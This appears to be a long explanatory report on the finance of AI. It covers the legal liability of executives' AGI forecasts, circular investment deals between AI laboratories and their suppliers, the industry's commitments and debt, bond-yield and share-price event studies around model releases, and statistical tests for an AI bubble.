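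### Why AGI forecasts are harder to prosecute

An investigator can disprove a claim about a product's present capability by examining the product, interviewing staff and counting how many orders people handled instead of the software. In 2026, a forecast of AGI by 2030 can't be tested this way. The investigator would have to show that the speaker didn't believe the forecast or hid facts that undermined it, and would need private messages or internal forecasts as evidence.

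The lack of an agreed definition of AGI also helps executives who promise it. If an executive promised AGI and delivered a very good coding assistant, they could cite whichever definition the assistant came closest to meeting. A prosecutor would first have to persuade a jury that the executive had meant something else.

Tesla's shareholders ran into similar problems when they sued over self-driving cars, a more clearly defined technology than AGI. For years, the company and its chief executive, Musk, had made optimistic statements about when its cars would drive themselves and how safe they were. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit in 2024, partly because the law protected statements about future plans.

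AGI forecasts can still create liability when they include factual claims. "We expect AGI by 2030" is an opinion, but "we expect AGI by 2030 because our latest model already does the work of our junior researchers" includes a claim about an existing model. If the model can't do that work, the statement resembles the Nate case. Investors looking for statements that a company will have to defend can find them in its claims about the present.

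Filing deadlines make it harder for investors to sue over long-range forecasts. A Section 11 claim must be filed within a year of when the investor discovered the misstatement, or should have, and no more than three years after the offering. For Anthropic's IPO, the three-year limit expires in November 2029. Investors suing over fraud in an earnings call or a private pitch have at most five years. If an executive predicts AGI within ten years and it doesn't arrive, it will be too late to sue over the prediction by the time the ten years are up.

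## How AI companies' spending becomes one another's revenue

A laboratory that expects much more capable AI has to reserve computing power years ahead, under contracts that are binding, unlike its predictions about AGI. The supplier is often one of the laboratory's investors. In a circular deal, a chip maker or cloud company invests in a laboratory, the laboratory spends the money on the investor's products, and the investor reports the purchase as revenue. The sale can be genuine, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer spending its own money.

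### Amazon's investment and Anthropic's purchases

Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also rents it computing power through Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The investment figures in this table come from Fortune (2026), and the purchase figure comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Amount | What it is | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
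| $8 billion | Amazon's investments from 2023 | Paid |
| $5 billion | Amazon's investment in spring 2026 | Paid |
| Up to $20 billion | Further investment by Amazon | Announced |
| At least $110 billion | Anthropic's purchases from AWS, May 2026 to April 2036 | Due over ten years |

The accounts treat each step of such a deal differently. Here is what happens to one dollar:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic $1 for shares. It has exchanged cash for another asset, so it records no revenue and no expense.
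2. Anthropic signs a contract to spend $1 at AWS. Amazon adds $1 to its backlog, the value of orders it has yet to fulfil.
3. Amazon supplies the computing power, and Anthropic pays for it with the same dollar. Amazon records $1 of revenue. If the chips, electricity and staff cost 65 cents (an invented figure), it also records a profit of 35 cents.

Amazon has its dollar back and has, in effect, bought the shares with 65 cents' worth of computing. That is a good deal if the shares are worth a dollar. If they turn out to be worthless, Amazon has given the computing away, even though it recorded a profitable sale at the time. It reports the loss on the shares later, in a different part of its accounts.

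Only step 3 is a sale. The backlog becomes revenue as Amazon delivers the services, but a rise in the value of its Anthropic shares never counts as revenue. In April 2026, Amazon valued its first $8 billion of investments in Anthropic at about $74 billion, a gain that came from the price other investors had paid for Anthropic's shares.

The $13 billion Amazon has paid could cover 12% of the $110 billion minimum for these purchases, and the further $20 billion would bring that to 30%. Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers or other investors.

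Amazon may have received a discount on Anthropic's shares because it supplies the company with computing power. It invested the $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, when other investors were offering more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At $800 billion, the same money would have bought less than half as many shares. If Anthropic accepted the lower price because it needed computing power, then it paid for part of that computing in discounted shares. In that case, the share price would understate what investors would pay for the company, and the cloud contract would understate what Anthropic pays for computing.

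### What Nvidia promised OpenAI and what it paid

Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article about a possible AI bust mentions circular deals. The usual example is Nvidia's plan, announced in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI filled data centres with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news. The company was worth over $4 trillion, so its market value increased by more than the full $100 billion.

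Nvidia and OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent for the $100 billion investment. In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said there was still no final agreement, according to Fortune (2025), and Nvidia warned in a filing that the investment might never happen. By February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", as quoted in The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

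Nvidia's next large deal with OpenAI was a guarantee. SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, is developing a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for up to 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover some of the lease and power payments and part of any fall in the site's value, up to a total of $105 billion. In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports these terms. Press reports in July had put the guarantee at about $250 billion, which sent Nvidia's shares down about 4.5% during the day. *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026) reports that the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default also reached a record that month. It was still low, at 0.82% of the amount insured.

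Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose existing shareholders include SoftBank and OpenAI. OpenAI will therefore rent from a company it partly owns, and SoftBank and Nvidia will each own part of both companies. The campus's first buildings should open in 2028, so Nvidia's 2026 revenue probably includes little or nothing from it.

### How a laboratory's trouble would spread

If a customer runs short of money, a supplier that has invested in it loses sales, and its stake falls in value. Nvidia could also lose money on its guarantee, which it would have to pay just when its chips were selling badly. Problems could also start with a supplier. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and its largest commercial partners, according to PitchBook (2026), so a reduced commitment from either would affect both Anthropic's revenue and its ownership.

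Part of Nvidia's reported profit depends on the value of its stakes in other companies. For the three months to July 26, 2026, it recorded $7.8 billion of gains on those stakes. Its holdings in private companies had grown from $3.8 billion to $47.9 billion in a year. If the AI companies among them lost value, Nvidia would have to report losses on those holdings even if its chip sales did not fall.

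Anthropic's contracts give its suppliers some protection. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Its contract with Microsoft is also hard to cancel, except for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. But these terms protect suppliers only if Anthropic can pay. At the end of September, it looked able to do so in the near term, with $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. It owed $70.7 billion over the following twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI was in a weaker position, since it was losing billions of dollars a quarter and struggling to complete its latest funding round.

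### Three trillion dollars of commitments

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, by Bloomberg's count. The Federal Reserve reached a similar total for a slightly different set of obligations at these five companies plus Nvidia and Broadcom. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) divides the Fed's total into more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the goods. None of this appears as debt on the companies' balance sheets. The Fed cautions against comparing it directly with debt, because the companies may never have to pay some of it and much of the rest is due far in the future.

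Anthropic's commitments had grown from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion by November 10. At least $276.2 billion of that goes to three cloud companies, including $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to Sean. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns a competing laboratory, $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

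Adding Anthropic's $901 billion in commitments to the big companies' $3 trillion would count some of the same computing power twice. When Amazon leases a building to serve Anthropic, Amazon's commitments include the rent, and Anthropic's include its payments to use the servers inside.

Borrowing pays for a growing share of the construction. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of the year's borrowing by financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6% in 2023. In Minsky's account of booms, prices fall when lenders pull back. His account therefore fits AI better now than it did when the big companies paid for construction out of their profits.

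Some of the debt is hard to trace. A company created for the deal bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. For *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors had to piece the arrangement together from four other companies' filings. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskier data-centre debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that such opacity can make a sell-off worse, because investors don't know who will bear the losses.

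### Lucent and its customers

Telecoms equipment makers financed their customers in the 1990s too. Lucent, the largest in the United States, lent new phone and internet companies money to buy its equipment, a practice called vendor finance. By 2000 it had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to 24% of its yearly revenue of about $34 billion.

One of these customers, Winstar, sold wireless internet connections to offices. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. Many similar companies failed around the same time, and the survivors bought less equipment. Lucent's revenue fell to about $21 billion in 2001 and $12 billion in 2002.

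Some of Lucent's sales had never been good evidence of demand. A bankruptcy court found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, to increase Lucent's reported revenue. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million that it had received shortly before Winstar's bankruptcy, and an appeals court upheld the order.

Nvidia's guarantees are about as large relative to its sales as Lucent's promises were. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*, Nvidia's maximum exposure in August 2026 was $108.5 billion. That is 23% of its latest quarterly revenue multiplied by four. Nvidia has also invested about $50 billion in AI laboratories. But it is far more profitable than Lucent was, and five months of profit at its latest rate would cover every guarantee. This somewhat overstates Nvidia's safety, because its profits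 would probably be falling if OpenAI defaulted.

### The case for supplier finance

Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier often knows its customers' business better than a bank does, and it can resell the equipment if they stop paying. Huang has called criticism of Nvidia's deals "ridiculous". Kress acknowledged in August that some people would call them circular financing, but said that "we're not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal for themselves.

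If the customer defaults, a guarantor loses about as much as a lender would, although Kress is right that a guarantee is not a loan. An outside lender's approval is also weaker evidence that the customer can repay when Nvidia has promised to cover part of the lender's losses.

A better defence is that people outside the industry are paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter, to $17.0 billion, which was enough to cover its $9.9 billion computing and infrastructure costs without money from investors. This isn't true of every laboratory, and it would not have been true of Anthropic in its early years.

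Several figures would show whether the defence is holding up:

- **Computing costs as a share of a laboratory's revenue.** Anthropic's rose from about 48% to 58% in the third quarter of 2026. If the share approached 100%, the company would need investors' money to pay for its computing and everything else.
- **How long customers take to pay.** Nvidia's average rose from 45 days to 60 in the quarter to July, according to the venture investor Tunguz, after two years at 43 to 46. At that quarter's sales, 15 more days amounts to about $16 billion of extra credit. Kress attributed the increase to large customers with good credit ratings, which is less worrying than credit for start-ups. A further rise would be harder to explain.
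- **Who is buying.** The largest cloud companies, which have other profitable businesses, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter. Everyone else bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The largest companies' purchases grew by about 71%, so Nvidia increasingly relies on customers that are more likely to need help.
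- **Sales to companies the supplier has financed.** Anthropic's minimum purchases alone are about 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog. Growth in the other 81% is better evidence of independent demand, provided that those customers aren't spending Amazon's money too.

### Expectations of AGI in the demand forecasts

AI laboratories sign these contracts because they forecast far higher sales. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year, while its latest revenue is $68 billion a year. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would have to average about $183 billion in revenue a year. Investors were already forecasting slightly more than that for 2028, so these contracts require rapid growth but not necessarily AGI.

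OpenAI's plans are more ambitious relative to its sales. The Ohio campus could reach 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia estimates the total cost of each gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion. At that rate, the full campus would cost $400 billion to $480 billion, at least ten times the $40 billion a year that OpenAI was taking in by late 2026. OpenAI said it wanted the campus to meet "growing demand for advanced AI" and to keep its lead in research "in pursuit of our mission". The first reason is an ordinary sales forecast. The second refers to AGI, since OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and OpenAI could use it to justify buying computing power before any customer wants it.

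OpenAI does not say how much of the campus each reason accounts for, so outsiders cannot calculate how much less it would order if it expected AGI later, though the payments are due on the same dates either way.

Suppliers then place orders of their own based on the laboratories' forecasts. Nvidia's commitments to buy memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. If a memory maker builds a factory to fill those orders, its shareholders will lose money if OpenAI has ordered too much because it expected AGI too soon, even if the company has no opinion about AGI.

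## Whether prices respond to news about AI capability

If investors are paying for AGI, the prices they pay should change when AI proves more or less capable than they expected. AI companies' share prices are an imperfect test of this because they also depend on ordinary sales, competition and interest rates. Some economists have therefore looked at government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any AI company's success.

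### What AGI should do to interest rates

In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon, whether they think it will go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest.

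The argument uses the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + θg

The real interest rate is r = ρ + θg, where g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive, and θ measures how much they want to smooth their spending over time. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If AI raises growth to 30%, the real rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but investors see a 5% chance of human extinction each year, ρ rises to about 6% and the real rate to about 8%.

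The actual real rate on 30-year US government bonds was far lower, at 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong. Rates have risen since then, but on December 4, 2026, ten-year US bonds still paid only about 5% before adjusting for inflation, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

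This is good evidence that investors aren't confident of an imminent explosion in growth, but it doesn't rule out a smaller chance. Suppose growth is 2% for eight years and then, only if AGI arrives, 30% for two years. With the same ρ and θ, the ten-year real rate depends on the chance of AGI as follows:

| Chance of AGI | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
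| 100% | 8.1% |

A 10% chance of AGI adds only 0.4 percentage points, which ordinary inflation news could easily hide. The same 10% chance could also be enough to support Anthropic's IPO price. In the $20 trillion example, the price required a 4.6% chance that AGI would arrive and pay off for shareholders, so it would have to pay off for them in just under half of the cases where it arrived.

The formula also omits some of the ways AI could affect interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of their argument, Chow and colleagues found that countries' real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth, but they list exceptions. If AI makes the future riskier as well as richer, people may save more in case they lose out. Rates also need not rise if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, because money would then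 stay valuable even to the rich.

Inequality could even reverse the result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite, with competition for wealth before AGI pushing rates up. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) used the industry's investment to infer expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a rise of only half a percentage point in the safe interest rate. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence against AGI than they seemed in 2023.

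### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, but researchers can exclude some of them by looking at how rates change around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. (A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it matures, so the yield falls when the bond's price rises.) The 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

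Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A 0.1-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower inflation expectations can't fully explain the drop.

To test whether the bond movements around model releases were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, movements as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 days on either side, they would occur 13% of the time. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models, gave less convincing results.

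Some releases disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi also sorted them by whether the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases when the date moved closer. This is some of the best evidence that investors react to news about AI progress in general, but the Ramsey formula predicts that yields would rise.

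Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to believe the chance was at least 2.9% a year before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

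In Maresca's model, if AI enriches people who own shares and threatens the wages of people who hold bonds, the bondholders will save more, and yields will fall even as the economy grows faster. The economist Ricardo Caballero has a more optimistic explanation for falling yields, in which AI makes wealthy investors richer and they save much of the gain, partly in bonds.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that faster growth makes the US government a better borrower because tax revenue rises with the economy, while most spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, and lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the cost of insuring US debt against default hardly moved around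 the releases, though it should have fallen if investors thought the government had become a safer borrower.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which added open-weight models to the sample, poses a harder problem for all these explanations. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around 24 closed releases but rose by about the same amount around 23 open ones. Across all 47, the change was close to zero. The technology is similar in both groups, so investors can't simply have been reacting to capability. They may have been reacting to who would profit from it, since anyone can run an open model. The dates may also have coincided with other news. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and Andrews and Farboodi report findings similar to their original ones after adding Meta and DeepSeek, two laboratories with open models.

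Andrews and Farboodi also found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much around the releases compared with random dates. For Nvidia, this is weak evidence that the releases had no effect. If its shares move by about 3% on an ordinary day, the average change over 30 separate windows of 61 trading days has a standard deviation of about 4%, and overlap between windows makes the average even less precise. The releases could have added or removed $200 billion of Nvidia's value without the study detecting it.

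### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also pay more for AI shares to protect themselves against losing income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that could lose much of its income to a sudden leap in AI. Most of the companies that would gain are private or don't exist yet, so shares in listed AI companies are the best protection the household can get, though only a partial one.

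In Chen's main example, the leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Dividends from AI shares more than triple, while those from other shares rise by a fifth. Because the household is poorer after the leap, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to it as before, given the degree of risk aversion Chen assumes. If the chance of a leap is 1% a year, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares, relative to their dividends.

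So a high price for AI shares doesn't necessarily mean that investors are optimistic. An investor who expected AI to make them poorer could knowingly accept a low average return on AI shares, as people do when they insure their houses. To such an investor, a dollar in the AGI case may be worth more than a dollar in the ordinary case, in which case a lower probability of AGI is enough to justify the price in the scenario formula.

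In Chen's model, a higher chance of extinction weakens the effect, because insurance is only useful if someone survives to collect it. The paper does not test whether investors think this way. AI agents wrote everything after the preface from Chen's outline, and Chen reports that he had to correct a handful of errors by hand.

### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Citrini report

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, is a better test than most later releases because few investors expected it. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated each company's exposure to generative AI, meaning how much of its work the technology could do or assist with, based on the tasks its employees perform. The paper then calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed companies and selling short those in the least exposed, which largely cancels out market-wide movements.

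This portfolio earned 5% in the two weeks after the release. A March 2024 version by Eisfeldt and colleagues gives 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% over ten trading days. The gain was larger at companies with more data. Hiring and profits after the release suggest that companies were replacing labour with AI, which is consistent with investors having expected lower wage bills. Investors were responding to news about capability, but they didn't need to believe in AGI to do so. They could simply have expected a chatbot to save a bank some clerical work.

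Better AI can also lower the price of AI shares. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia fell 17% and lost about $590 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. A week earlier, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Investors feared that laboratories would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. Shares in Apple and Meta, which stood to pay less for AI, rose that day.

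If investors had been paying mainly for AGI, R1 should have looked like good news, since it suggested that AGI would be cheaper to build. Instead, they worried about who would keep the profits. They may have been wrong about that too, because cheaper AI can increase demand for chips by making more uses worthwhile, and Nvidia's sales kept growing rapidly. The delay is also a problem for event studies, because a researcher who measured Nvidia's return over the three days after R1 came out would have missed the fall entirely.

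In February 2026, share prices moved without any new AI capability. Citrini Research published a scenario set in 2028 in which AI puts many well-paid office workers out of a job, they default on their mortgages, and share prices collapse. Millions of people read the report, and on February 23 the S&P 500 fell. IBM and the software company Datadog also fell, while investors bought Kroger, a grocery chain, and Clorox, which makes cleaning products.

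The report contained a story rather than data, so investors who already had the facts should have learned nothing from it. But it may have made some think through a possibility they had ignored. It may also have given nervous investors a signal to sell at the same time, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. Tariffs were also in the headlines that day, so the report wasn't the only reason to sell.

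Eisfeldt and colleagues found that companies exposed to AI gained value in 2022, whereas several exposed companies lost value in 2026. The two results are compatible because the companies were exposed in different ways. A company benefits if AI can do its employees' work but suffers if AI can replace its product, and by 2026 investors were worried about software companies' products. The purchases of Kroger and Clorox fit Chen's theory less well, since investors who feared losing their incomes to AI apparently sought safety in companies that sell groceries and cleaning products.

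### The Riemann hypothesis and the autumn of 2026

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

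The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually clear surprise about AI capability. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the Lean community verified the proof, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected one in 2035. The news broke on a Friday just after the stock market closed, so investors had a weekend to think about it.

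AI shares were already falling when Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude. Two weeks before the proof, the S&P 500 had dropped 4.4% in an AI sell-off after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) asked why the proof wasn't immediately rescuing the market. On December 4, two weeks after the proof, an index of chip makers fell 6.4% and Nvidia fell nearly 8%, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

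Several other things happened on December 4. Nvidia confirmed that it was delaying its quarterly report because of serious weaknesses in its internal controls, and its chief executive was under scrutiny over advanced chips that had ended up in China. The Federal Reserve was about to raise interest rates. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below what the company had expected for the quarter.

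Share prices on such a day can't show how investors judged the proof. If it had added 3% to Nvidia's value and the other news had removed 11%, an observer would have seen only a fall of about 8%. Good news about AI can also lower prices by itself, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model.

Investors also had reasons to think the proof wouldn't affect profits much, starting with the fact that customers don't pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus pointed out that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and argued that the result did not mean AGI had arrived. An investor who agreed would have had little reason to raise their estimate of p, the chance that AGI arrives and pays off for shareholders.

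However, the episode counts against the idea that impressive AI results are enough to keep prices up. In the same weeks, investors reacted strongly to news about revenue. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, were up 15% in Tokyo early on December 4 but closed down 7%, partly because of the report on OpenAI's sales.

Anthropic did much better than the rest of the industry. Its shares rose more than 4% on December 4 to a record, their seventh straight daily gain. The Riemann proof may have helped, since Anthropic's model made it possible. In the $20 trillion example, raising p by one percentage point adds $194 billion to the company's value, or about 13% of its IPO price. But the run of gains began only on November 25, the third trading day after the announcement, and trouble at OpenAI was good news for its main competitor. A gain at one laboratory while chip makers fall is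 what one would expect if investors were changing their minds about who will win, rather than about when AGI will arrive.

### Testing what executives say about AGI

Executives' statements about AGI are harder to study than model releases because many coincide with financial results or product launches, and most contain little news. When a chief executive who predicted AGI within three years in January repeats the prediction in March, investors have nothing new to react to, even if they believed it the first time. A researcher would have to find occasions when an executive changed a forecast, but executives rarely give forecasts precise enough to compare. Studying only the famous statements would bias the result, since some of them are famous because the share price moved.

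A study of whether statements about AGI move share prices would need a large sample. If a laboratory's shares typically move 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, and a statement about AGI raises them by 1%, the study would need about 125 unrelated statements to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The result for a single statement could depend even on the hour at which the price is measured. On December 4, Anthropic's shares were down 1% in the early afternoon and up more than 4% at the close.

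Conditions are rarely right for testing whether share prices respond to news about AI capability. Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven progress was specific and new, but Anthropic published it before its shares had begun trading, in the same document as its latest revenue and losses. A more useful statement would come from a listed company, at a time known to the minute, with no product or financial results attached. Researchers could then check whether it moved the AGI forecasts on Metaculus as well as the share price. If only the share price moved, investors may have been reacting to something other than AGI.

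## Tests for an AI bubble and the market fall of 2026

Event studies can show what moved a share price, but not whether the price was justified. To test for a bubble, economists either estimate what the shares are worth or look for a pattern in prices that bubbles produce but ordinary growth does not. By May 2026, researchers had tried or proposed both approaches for AI companies. The sharp fall in AI shares that autumn made it more urgent to know whether there had been a bubble, but didn't prove there had been one, because justified prices can fall too.

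### Dating a bubble from prices alone

From day to day, a share price behaves much like a random walk, in which the best guess for tomorrow's price is today's plus a tiny return. But in a bubble, investors hold overpriced shares only if they expect the excess to keep growing, so the excess should grow by larger and larger dollar amounts until it dominates the price. In 2011 the economists Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu used this idea to date the dot-com bubble. In *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), Sarkar and Wells adapted that method to AI shares.

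The method relies on one equation:

price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + effect of recent price changes + random shock

If δ (delta) is 1, the price follows a random walk, with μ (mu) as its steady drift. If δ is above 1, the expected rise gets larger as the price gets higher, and economists call the price explosive. Sarkar and Wells look for explosive periods in five steps:

1. Estimate δ from the first part of the price record.
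2. Add one more day of prices, estimate δ again, and repeat until the record ends.
3. Each time, multiply δ – 1 by the number of days used. An estimate of 1.002 from 500 days gives a score of 1.0.
4. Date the start of a bubble when the score rises above a tenth of the natural logarithm of the number of days and stays there for at least two months. For 500 days, this threshold is 0.62. About 90% of simulated random walks score lower.
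5. Date the end when the score drops below half of the logarithm (3.1 for 500 days) and stays there for a month. This threshold is higher because the score climbs steeply during a bubble, and about 90% of simulated bubbles exceed it.

The older method assumes that a share's volatility is constant. A few big jumps in a turbulent month can then look like explosive growth, so Sarkar and Wells set their thresholds using simulated prices whose volatility changes. The older method identifies a bubble in Nvidia from June to November 2023, which they consider a false alarm.

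They tested twelve companies with daily prices from 2018 to 2026: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Five had a pronounced explosive period:

| Company | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Still under way when the data ended |
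| Alphabet | October 2025 | Still under way when the data ended |
| Micron | October 2025 | Still under way when the data ended |

Meta, Palantir, Broadcom and ASML had shorter episodes. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had no lasting one, and neither did the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026. So the study found explosive prices at particular companies, mostly chip makers, rather than across the market. The same method dates the Nasdaq's dot-com bubble from April 1995 to September 2000.

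### Why an explosive price can be justified

Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, roughly eightfold. Over almost the same period, its yearly profit rose from $4.4 billion to $72.9 billion, nearly seventeenfold. If a company's profits grow explosively, its share price should too, and a test that uses only prices cannot distinguish this from a bubble. To tell the two apart, Phillips, Wu and Yu also tested the dividends of Nasdaq companies. The dividends did not grow explosively in the 1990s, which made a bubble a better explanation for the prices. Sarkar and Wells did not test profits or dividends.

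The end date of a bubble can also mislead, because "collapse" in this method means that the price has stopped growing explosively. Nvidia's shares reached $147 two months after the date given for their bubble's collapse. The method also allows only one bubble per company, so it could not have identified a second one in Nvidia's shares.

Chance could also explain some of the results. Sarkar and Wells ran a yes-or-no test on each company for 2022 to 2026, and six of the twelve came out as explosive. One random walk in ten would pass this test, so one or two of the twelve should pass by luck. Six is well above that, but chip makers' shares rise and fall together, so false positives would tend to occur together too. Only Micron's 95% confidence interval for δ was entirely above 1, and an ordinary random walk remains possible for most of the others.

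The test also misses some bubbles. In simulations, it detected about 98% of long bubbles that started early in the record, but only 64% of short ones that started halfway through. Its negative result for the Nasdaq is therefore only weak evidence against a bubble.

### Comparing prices with estimates of value

The alternative is to estimate fundamental value directly. Wang and Chen propose measuring "residual exuberance", the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated value. If a share costs $150, the residual is 0.41 for an analyst who thinks it is worth $100 and 0.07 for one who thinks it is worth $140. Fama's objection to bubble claims applies here, since a large residual may mean that either the price or the analyst's model is wrong.

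Wang and Chen therefore want several kinds of evidence before calling anything a bubble: a high and rising residual, explosive prices, extreme investor sentiment and weak sales. They would also look for a pattern that some physicists associate with crashes, in which prices grow faster than exponentially while swinging up and down at shorter and shorter intervals. Models of this pattern need careful calibration, because a flexible enough curve can fit many price records that did not end in a crash.

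They conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most danger in highly valued private laboratories, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They think the largest listed suppliers have substantial support from revenue and high profit margins. Sarkar and Wells, writing in the same month, found explosive prices mainly among those listed suppliers. The two findings are compatible, because a price can be explosive and still have profits behind it, and the date-stamping method needs a long record of daily prices, which private companies don't have.

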